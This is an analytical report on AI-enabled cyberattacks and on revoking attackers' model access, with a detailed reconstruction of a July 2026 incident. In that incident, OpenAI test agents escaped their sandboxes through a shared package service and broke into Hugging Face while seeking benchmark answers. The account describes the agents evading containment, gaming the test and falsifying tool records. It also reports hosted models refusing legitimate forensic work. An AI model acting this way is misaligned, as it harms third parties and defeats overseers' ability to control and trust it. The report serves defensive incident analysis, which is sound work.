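| Agent-run intrusion | Stops the agent if it has no other key or model. Stolen passwords and planted programs still work. | Has the same effect, for every key on the account. | Stops the agent if it runs there. The attacker can start it again elsewhere. | Protects the disconnected machines. The agent can continue against others. |

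The first two cuts have no effect on finished AI-written malware, and the other two may not stop ransomware that creates its encryption key on the victim's machine.

Revoking a key works best against LLM-enabled malware, because every copy of a program usually carries the same key. If a hundred infected computers share a key, the key's owner or the provider can stop the malware on all of them at once, including computers whose users don't know they are infected. Revocation comes too late for victims whose files have already been stolen.

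An agent leaves more behind. Even if the agent never runs again, the victim still has to find and remove any user accounts and ordinary malware it planted.

### PromptLock and QUIETVAULT

Two programs from 2025 show how malware can use a model without an attacker's account that the provider could close. That August, the security company ESET found samples of one, PromptLock, on VirusTotal and announced it as the first known AI-powered ransomware. Researchers at New York University then explained that they had built it as a prototype for a study and uploaded it during testing, so it shows only what attackers could do.

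PromptLock carries fixed prompts and sends them to gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The model runs on Ollama, free software that lets people run models on their own hardware, so OpenAI never receives the prompts. The model writes short Lua scripts, which PromptLock runs to list the victim's files, choose the valuable ones, copy them and encrypt them.

The gpt-oss-20b model file is more than ten gigabytes, so it is awkward to install on every victim's computer. ESET thought an attacker would be more likely to keep the model on one server and route requests to it from the victim's network. Defenders could then stop new scripts by blocking that connection or shutting down the server. But the model needs only about 16 gigabytes of memory, so the server could be a good laptop in the attacker's home.

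QUIETVAULT, which Google's threat researchers saw in real attacks, uses the victim's own AI tools. This JavaScript program steals access tokens for GitHub and npm, which developers use to store and share code. It then looks for AI command-line tools installed on the computer and prompts them to search for other secrets. It uploads what it finds to a public GitHub repository.

Closing the account behind such a request would punish the victim, and the next infection would use a different account. A provider could instead look for the same prompt from many unrelated customers and refuse to answer it. That would stop the AI search, but QUIETVAULT would still steal GitHub and npm tokens because it uses ordinary code for that. Revoking those tokens and taking down the repository would probably protect the victim more.

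### The trade in other people's keys

Attackers can use a commercial model without an account in their own name by stealing access or buying it from someone who has stolen it. Microsoft's case against a group it calls Storm-2139 is an early example. According to Microsoft, members collected customers' keys that had been exposed online, used them to enter AI services including its own, and resold the access with instructions for making forbidden images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. This was not a malware case, but someone selling access to malware authors could get keys in the same way.

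Microsoft sued in a US federal court in December 2024 and, with the court's permission, seized a website central to the operation. In February 2025 it named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Seizing the website interrupted the business that supplied stolen keys to customers, whereas revoking the keys would have blocked only the use of those keys.

Newer sellers offer access to models specifically for hacking. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes research by the security company Bitsight on 16 criminal forums between February and August 2026. One seller offered MONST3R-AI, a tool that uses stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google API keys to scan targets for weaknesses. The buyer enters the keys, a spending limit and a list of targets into a panel, and the keys' owners pay for the scans.

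The seller claimed 1,072 findings on 199 scanned machines, but Bitsight could not verify this. The tool's design matters more than those figures, because a tool that accepts many keys from several companies can keep working when one provider revokes a key. Because of the spending limit, owners also can't rely on a large bill to reveal the theft, so they should watch for requests from unfamiliar addresses or at unusual hours.

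Resold access is cheap. A reseller called CloseRouter advertised GLM, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Z.ai, at $0.053 per million input tokens, when the official price was $1.12. A reseller that paid the official price would lose money charging 5% of it, so CloseRouter is probably using access or hardware that somebody else pays for, or supplying a different model from the one advertised.

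Bitsight also found that mentions of open-weight models such as GLM and DeepSeek rose sharply on the forums. Members rank models by how readily they comply, and some members remove the safety training themselves. Forum posts measure interest rather than attacks, but the trend is bad for providers, who can't revoke access to a copy someone runs privately.

### Britain's assessment in November 2026

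The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen attackers use both kinds of access. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (24 November 2026), three of its officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that professional testers designed to let a model plan and run an attack. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the officials as saying that attackers combined these frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

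The most prominent framework was Artex. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission in October, and that the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC named five others and said that "different tools come and go". The models inside them come and go too. An attacker who loses a reseller can probably connect the framework to another reseller or to an open-weight model without learning a new way to work.

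The frameworks don't need the best model either. Johnson quotes CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui as saying that dozens of groups now delegate decisions to AI agents and that older open models such as DeepSeek work well enough for many of them. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the agent a target and very little guidance. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send its own commands to a database.

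The NCSC's assessment suggests that closing model accounts alone will not stop such attacks. But its officials also said that none of the weaknesses was new, that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything they had seen, and that the attacks were noisy enough to detect easily. They warned that future frameworks might be quieter. For now, a victim who monitors their systems has a good chance of cutting the connection, whichever model the attacker uses.

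### How much access an attacker keeps

A simple, illustrative model shows what repeated revocation can achieve. Suppose a stolen key works for d hours before somebody revokes it, and the attacker then needs r hours to get another. Over many such cycles, the attacker has access for this share of the time:

share = d ÷ (d + r).

| | Replacement takes 1 hour | Replacement takes 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
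| Revocation takes 48 hours | 98% | 67% |
| Revocation takes 1 hour | 50% | 4% |

The attacker's share depends only on the ratio of the two times, because the formula is the same as 1 ÷ (1 + r/d). Halving the time to revocation therefore has the same effect as doubling the time to replacement. If a provider takes 48 hours to revoke a key (d = 48) and the attacker can buy another in one hour (r = 1), either change lowers the attacker's share only from 98% to 96%.

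The provider and the key's owner can shorten d by watching for unusual use, but they have less control over r, which depends on how many keys are for sale. Software companies can lengthen r by finding keys in public code before criminals do, and courts can by closing resellers. Fast detection and a scarce supply of keys work much better together than either does alone.

Attackers can avoid most of the delay by keeping spares. If an attacker has k independent sources of access, each working for a share a of the time, at least one works for

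1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

of the time. Four sources that each work 4% of the time give access 15% of the time. Four that each work 50% of the time give access 94% of the time. Independence is the important assumption. If all four keys came from one reseller and investigators find its whole stock, they can revoke all of them together. This is a good reason for providers to tell one another about related keys.

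The average also doesn't show how revocation affects a single attack. The agent in Argentina needed 90 minutes, so it would have finished on its first key if revocation took 48 hours. If each key lasted one hour and the agent could resume where it stopped, a one-hour wait for a new key would have meant it finished two and a half hours after it started. A 24-hour wait would have delayed it until the next day, which wouldn't have stopped the attack but would have given the victim's staff another day to notice the first hour of scanning.

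None of this applies once the attacker switches to an open-weight model on a private computer. Nobody can revoke access to that model, so d has no limit and the share approaches 100%. The attacker spends the replacement time only once, to set up the model. After that, the effect of the cutoff depends on how much worse the new model is than the one they lost.

### How good the substitutes are

Open-weight models now trail the best hosted models on hacking tasks by roughly four to seven months. The most detailed published comparison is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI ran models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does, and on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning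 to end.

GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on the short tasks as hosted models from four months earlier. On the ranges it matched a model almost seven months older, though AISI regards this as weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than tasks. Open-weight models had trailed hosted ones by six to ten months through most of 2025.

Later measurements agree fairly well. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on a combined index from the research group Epoch AI, on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) covers a newer model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which released it in October and published its weights in November.

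| Measurement | Open-weight model | How far behind hosted models |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026, ranges | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026, combined index | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI, December 2026, three new ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 4 months at release, 5 when the weights appeared |

When hosted models are improving quickly, an open-weight model that is a few months behind can be much less capable. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company that would take a human expert about 20 hours. A hosted model, Claude Mythos Preview, first completed it in April 2026. Two months later, the best open-weight model did about as well as an older hosted model up to step 11, then made no further progress. An attacker who lost access to Mythos Preview that summer and switched to the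 open-weight model might have been unable to finish such an attack alone.

The loss was temporary. By December, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched June's Claude Mythos 5 on ranges with stronger defences than The Last Ones, though neither model completed AISI's hardest range. In a joint British and American test, the earlier Kimi K3 had been much weaker than the leading American models at writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block any of the exploit writing.

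Meanwhile, hosted models had moved ahead again. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a cyber range with better security than The Last Ones and no route deliberately left open. Both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost at $168 and reports that the NCSC expects open-weight models to reach similar ability during 2027.

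These tests probably exaggerate how much a criminal loses by being banned. AISI tested the OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off, but an ordinary customer gets a model that should refuse much of the same work, so the fair comparison is between a stronger model that often refuses and a weaker one that seldom does. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, and its choice of techniques may have favoured its own models, but AISI also met little resistance from open-weight models.

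For some crimes the gap doesn't matter. PROMPTSTEAL needed a model only to write one-line Windows commands, which much older models can do. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) tested a harder task, giving GLM-5.3 security fixes that the makers of the Firefox browser had published but not yet sent to users. The model worked out the flaws from the fixes and built attacks that could steal files and passwords from anyone who opened a web page. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

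The best open-weight models are so large that they need expensive hardware, which most attackers would have to rent. This leaves defenders one advantage, because a hosting company can switch that hardware off. The advantage may not last long for any given level of ability. A study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less before, though it measured general ability rather than hacking.

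### The case for cutting access anyway

People who favour cutting off access accept that attackers can find substitutes, but argue that a substitute is usually worse, that switching takes effort, that attackers make mistakes when rushed, and that each cutoff produces evidence.

The measurements support the claim that substitute models are weaker, mainly for long and difficult attacks. This weakness matters most to people who depend heavily on a model. For instance, the British ransomware seller whom Anthropic banned might have struggled to notice a weaker model's encryption error that a skilled programmer could correct.

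Forcing an attacker to change models slows them down but mostly doesn't cost them more money. AISI estimates that one long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A cheaper model may need more attempts, but an attacker who switches could easily end up paying less. Switching takes work, because someone has to rent a suitable machine, install the model and adjust the software around it. A group with a good framework can reuse that work in dozens of attacks, while a beginner may give up.

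Members of Storm-2139 made mistakes under pressure. After Microsoft seized the website and the case became public, they argued online about who the defendants were, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another. People who lose access to a legitimate service and buy from criminals instead may also end up in leaked customer data that the police can read. Pogorelec reports that someone breached WormGPT, a chatbot sold to criminals, and exposed the email addresses, payment data and subscription levels of about 19,000 users.

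Revoking a leaked key can also help its owner discover the leak, and a seized server may hold the attacker's tools and a list of other victims. These gains are larger if the companies involved act together. Suppose an agent uses keys from two model providers and runs on a rented server. If one provider revokes its key first, the attacker can copy the tools and move before the others act. If both providers and the server's host act at an agreed time, the attacker loses both models and the machine, and the host keeps a copy of the disk.

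But investigators can also lose sight of an attacker after a ban. Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic can observe misuse only of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring. If Anthropic bans fewer hackers next year, some may have given up, but others may be using models that no provider monitors. Reports from victims would be a better test of whether bans stop attacks, because victims can still see an attack after the attacker changes models.

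## Does detection come soon enough? The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hugging Face and OpenAI have both published detailed timelines of the July 2026 intrusion, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had developed the models and was running them itself, so it could stop them without tracing a customer or waiting for a court order. This should have been the easiest case for a provider or host to stop in time.

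### How a test became an attack

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a flaw in a program and write an attack that uses it. OpenAI ran the test without the usual safeguards against hacking to measure the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, a research model that the company never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

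Each agent worked in a sandbox with no direct internet access. But the sandboxes shared an internal service that supplied software packages, and the agents discovered that they could use it to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet. Agents with impossible tasks had the most reason to explore. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

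OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the messages and transcripts. Two work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents were looking there for information that would help them cheat on the test. They got in by using access tokens that Hugging Face users had exposed online and by exploiting flaws in how the company processed uploaded datasets.

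### The warnings before the break-in

The break-in began at 04:38 UTC on 11 July, when an agent first obtained secret data from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had several earlier chances to stop it.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff or systems could have seen | Time before the break-in | What stopping the attack would have required |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using a message board, and forbidden internet access | About 46 days | Treating this as a security incident |
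| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network and using the package service to move around it | 14 days | Halting the test and keeping agents off the shared service |
| 5 July | Agents with administrator control of the package service | 5 days | Understanding the messages before restarting |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reaching a public website | 3 days 4½ hours | An alarm for internet access through the service, and someone ready to stop every run |
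| 10 July, 09:41 | An agent sharing 14 Hugging Face tokens with the others | 19 hours | A monitor that read the agents' messages or reasoning |

The response to the 27 June warning is the hardest to excuse. A security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and the message board. The on-call staff then advised that the run didn't need to stop. It continued for another week, until late on 4 July, when the agents overloaded the package service and caused it to fail.

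The next day, OpenAI's responders found that agents had taken control of the service, so they took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI brought a clean copy online early on 6 July, with the known flaws blocked, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July. The first agents in the outside researchers' data started at about 21:00 that day, and agents were on the internet again three hours later.

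Halting the run on 27 June would not have been enough by itself. OpenAI cut the agents off on 5 July but restarted the tests two days later with a shared service that still had undiscovered flaws. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the agents' messages. The preserved storage probably contained many of those messages, but preserving it could have helped only if someone had worked out what they meant before the restart.

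OpenAI's next alarm came at 12:03 on 19 July, eleven and a half days after agents first reached the internet and more than eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face. A monitoring tool had detected unusual account activity as agents in later tests attacked OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alarm and didn't find the connection to Hugging Face until the following day.

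OpenAI now uses models to monitor agents' reasoning and actions across more of its research. It says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been early enough if the team had then stopped the tests, but on 27 June people had looked at real evidence and let the run continue. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or response, which were outside the agreed scope of their work. A monitor that catches a known incident in hindsight may still raise too many false alarms in daily use.

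### A weekend at Hugging Face

The break-in started on Saturday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company uses a language model to sort through its security telemetry and that it found the intrusion by connecting several signals. This supports the view that defenders should watch behaviour, because the company did not need to know which model was attacking, or even that a model was involved.

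However, Evron reports in *Lessons Learned from the Hugging Face Security Team*, based on a briefing by the company, that its systems raised alerts at too low a level of severity. Legitimate agents on the platform also behave in ways that resemble an attack. The training organisation SANS adds that the early scouting looked like weak signals, each too minor to escalate. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend delayed its response.

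A faster response would have mattered at several points. Agents obtained secrets at 04:38 on Saturday but did not run a command on Hugging Face's servers until 16:07. If the company had replaced the exposed credentials in those eleven and a half hours, the next steps might have been much harder. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) puts the time from the first foothold to full control of a server at 4 hours and 53 minutes. Within 13 hours of the 16:07 command, agents had administrator access to several groups of machines. They downloaded private source code early on Monday.

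Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents that day. The daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that 91% of the roughly 12,700 actions recorded from Saturday to Monday took place before Monday. Detection probably prevented further damage, but it came after most of the attack.

At about 01:30 on Sunday, many agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process shut them down, because the agents had not discussed running out of time together. If so, this halt on the computers running the agents did more to slow the attack than anything the victim had done by then, although nobody seems to have ordered it for that purpose.

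The lockout did work on the agents that remained. Hugging Face revoked credentials and contacted Modal, a cloud computing company, to remove the agents from a customer's sandbox, which they had used as a base. One agent considered making itself a new token for another service, found that it no longer had access to the system it needed, and decided to wait. The agents were still running on OpenAI's machines, but they could no longer get into Hugging Face.

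### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face could tell that it was dealing with agents because they repeated actions that had already succeeded, did many things at once, and left text from the benchmark in their traces. These signs did not identify the model, and when the company disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know whether the agents used a hosted model or an open-weight one. Searching Hugging Face's network traffic for a model's address or key would probably not have helped, because the agents contacted their models from OpenAI's side.

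OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files saved from an outside storage account that the agents had used. They asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned it had already replaced two of them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this as the moment OpenAI discovered its own role.

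Hugging Face's investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same storage account. If Hugging Face had found the server name by 17 July and shared it, the companies might have made the link three days sooner. They solved the case by comparing records, without having to decide whether a model had written a particular piece of code.

The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised what had happened. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under US computer fraud law. A prosecutor would have to address the fact that no person chose the target.

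### Reading 17,600 actions

Investigators recovered some of the agents' logs from the Modal sandbox and matched them with Hugging Face's records. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions, which the company grouped into about 6,280 clusters.

According to Evron, the hosted models that refused to help with this work included Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The model helped decode most of the programs and commands that the agents had encrypted, which was easier because the agents had left encryption keys behind. Hugging Face says that with models, work that would normally take days took hours.

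OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme for defenders, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. This should reduce refusals from OpenAI's models in a future incident, but companies have to arrange such access in advance with each provider separately.

The outside researchers had the opposite problem, because their model was willing to help but had been involved in the attack. They had six days to examine about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made mistakes and often accepted the attacking agents' view of events. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign of deliberate deception, but were not confident they would have noticed it.

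This analysis used roughly $400,000 worth of model access. Evron estimates $100,000 for the attack itself. The figures measure different things, but they suggest that investigating a large agent-run intrusion can cost more than carrying one out.

### Debris that looked like attack tools

The agents scattered benchmark code across Hugging Face's network. Some of it closely resembled rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence on a computer. The code was harmless, but responders often couldn't tell. iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise* reports that they rebuilt a system whenever they were unsure about it. They ended up rebuilding about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies.

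Small doubts about individual machines add up. If responders are 99% sure that each of 100 suspicious machines is clean, and any mistakes are independent, the chance that all 100 are clean is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. One missed rootkit could let an intruder back into the network. Rebuilding the machines removes this risk without anyone having to explain every file, although responders should copy the evidence first.

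The logs also contained thousands of lines of incoherent text and comments that read like an agent thinking aloud. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which hundreds of security chiefs reviewed, lists such text among the signs of an AI-driven attack. It recommends ignoring malformed commands as routine noise but looking closely at text that resembles reasoning. This advice is useful for now, but a human attacker could easily paste in such text to mislead investigators.

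Hugging Face's first statement mentioned "decoy activity", which implies an attempt to deceive. A SANS article by one of the post-mortem's authors says the agents fabricated evidence "without meaning to". The SANS explanation seems more likely for the debris at Hugging Face, because the agents had brought their test materials with them and parallel agents often lost track of what others had done.

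On OpenAI's side, some of the fabrication was deliberate. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts for cheating, so they looked for ways to alter the transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool records in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. These records showed a different command from the one the agent had run. Every case they found was a small, obvious test, but they could not rule out subtler cases.

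This weakens the usual assumption that tool records are more reliable than what an agent writes about its work. That holds only if the agent can't control the software that produces the records. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. OpenAI may have been describing other attempts or a separate log. Even so, investigators can't treat the transcripts alone as a complete record.

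### Where the accounts differ

Hugging Face's timeline covers four and a half days because it starts on 9 July, when the agents were still preparing outside its network. The Decoder says the attack lasted two and a half days, which is about the length counted from the break-in on 11 July.

The two companies say the agents were trying to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had already found a way to generate the answers, but thought the scorer might reject them as cheating. Wijk and colleagues' account is more convincing because they could read the agents' messages and reasoning, whereas Hugging Face had to infer the motive from the agents' actions. If they are right, the attack looks pointless, because OpenAI's scorer didn't read transcripts and would apparently have accepted the answers the agents already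 had.

The agents were very good at breaking in, but they don't seem to have got the answers they were looking for. OpenAI describes them as having "successfully completed" their objectives, but the post-mortem concludes that they failed, because they took partial material from a related benchmark, CyberGym, and not the ExploitGym answers. Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that the agents had fooled the scorer by 13 July.

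SANS reports that Hugging Face said no user data was taken, but the company's timeline lists five customer datasets that the agents accessed, all apparently related to the benchmarks. OpenAI adds that agents downloaded four private code repositories. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that finding no bulk theft in the logs reviewed does not prove that nothing left the network.

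The damage could have been much worse. Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that most of the agents' actions failed. One of its investigators noticed that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to its cloud systems, they used a setting that only simulates the result. A ransomware gang with the same access for the same two and a half days would probably not have limited itself to simulations.

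### How fast other attacks move

Hugging Face had hours between the most important steps, but other victims have had less time. Zero Hunt's *AI Agent Post-Exploitation Is Real* describes an attack that the security company Sysdig recorded on 10 May 2026. After an attacker broke into a public server, an agent stole cloud credentials and copied a database in under an hour. It used 11 network addresses, so blocking one would not have stopped it. Unit 42 reports that the fastest thefts it has investigated took 72 minutes.

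Under OpenAI's new procedure, its monitors should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. An hour would have been soon enough at almost every stage of the Hugging Face intrusion, but too late to save the database in the attack that Sysdig recorded. By the one-hour standard, OpenAI was also far too slow in September, when it took two and a half hours to stop an agent that had reached an outside chatbot.

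The attack that Google reported in November, apparently with no human input at any stage, makes slow responses riskier. Removing people may not make each step much faster, since human review in the GTG-1002 espionage campaign took minutes while the model's work took hours. But it has a bigger effect: attacks no longer have to wait for someone to wake up, and one group can run many at once. Defenders who need someone to be available at the weekend therefore lose more time than attackers do.

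### When to stop without asking

An automatic cut-off would remove the wait for a person to decide what to do, but it would also act on false alarms. The share of alarms that are false depends on the base rate, meaning the proportion of agents that are misbehaving. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Suppose there were 30,000, of which 1,200 were misusing the package service, and that a monitor catches 90% of such agents and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 1,080 misbehaving agents and 288 harmless ones, so 79% of its alarms would be correct. In a quieter week with 30 misbehaving agents, it would flag 27 of them and about 300 harmless ones, so 8% of its alarms would be correct.

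Even 8% can justify a halt if stopping is cheap. Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, L the damage that stopping would prevent, and C the cost of stopping by mistake. Stopping is worthwhile on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C ÷ (C + L).

Suppose a halt would prevent $10 million of damage. If a mistaken halt wastes $20,000 of computing time, OpenAI should stop the test whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 0.2%. If wrongly taking its service offline would cost Hugging Face $1 million, its threshold would be about 9%, so the same alarm, with an 8% chance of being real, would not justify a shutdown. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a laboratory should stop its own tests far more readily than a company should cut off its customers.

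Repeated false alarms may also lead staff to ignore the alarms or turn the system off. A company can reduce this problem by starting with a smaller cut, which has a lower C and therefore needs less certainty. For example, Hugging Face could automatically revoke one suspicious token or block one machine's outbound traffic, and leave a person to decide whether to take the whole service offline.

Better signals help more, and the post-mortem recommends planting decoys, such as fake credentials and servers that no honest user has reason to touch. An agent can't easily tell them from real ones, and an attempt to use one is much stronger evidence of an attack than an unusual burst of traffic. The 14 tokens that agents shared on 10 July came from a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. A decoy among them could have warned the company 19 hours before the break-in. Hugging Face could also have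 searched its public datasets for working tokens and revoked them. Honest users would have had to do little more than create new ones.

A laboratory can set its automatic halt to trigger on equally clear events, because an agent in a sealed test has no legitimate reason to reach the public internet or gain administrator control of a shared service. Anthropic and Meta have also had similar incidents during tests. OpenAI is adding its own decoys and working on tools that would end a test if nobody responds to an alarm. It has since built the 35-second halt system, which could have stopped the agents within a minute of their first connection on 8 July if a monitor had recognised that connection. To keep them stopped, OpenAI would also have needed a rule against restarting the test until someone could explain how they had got out.
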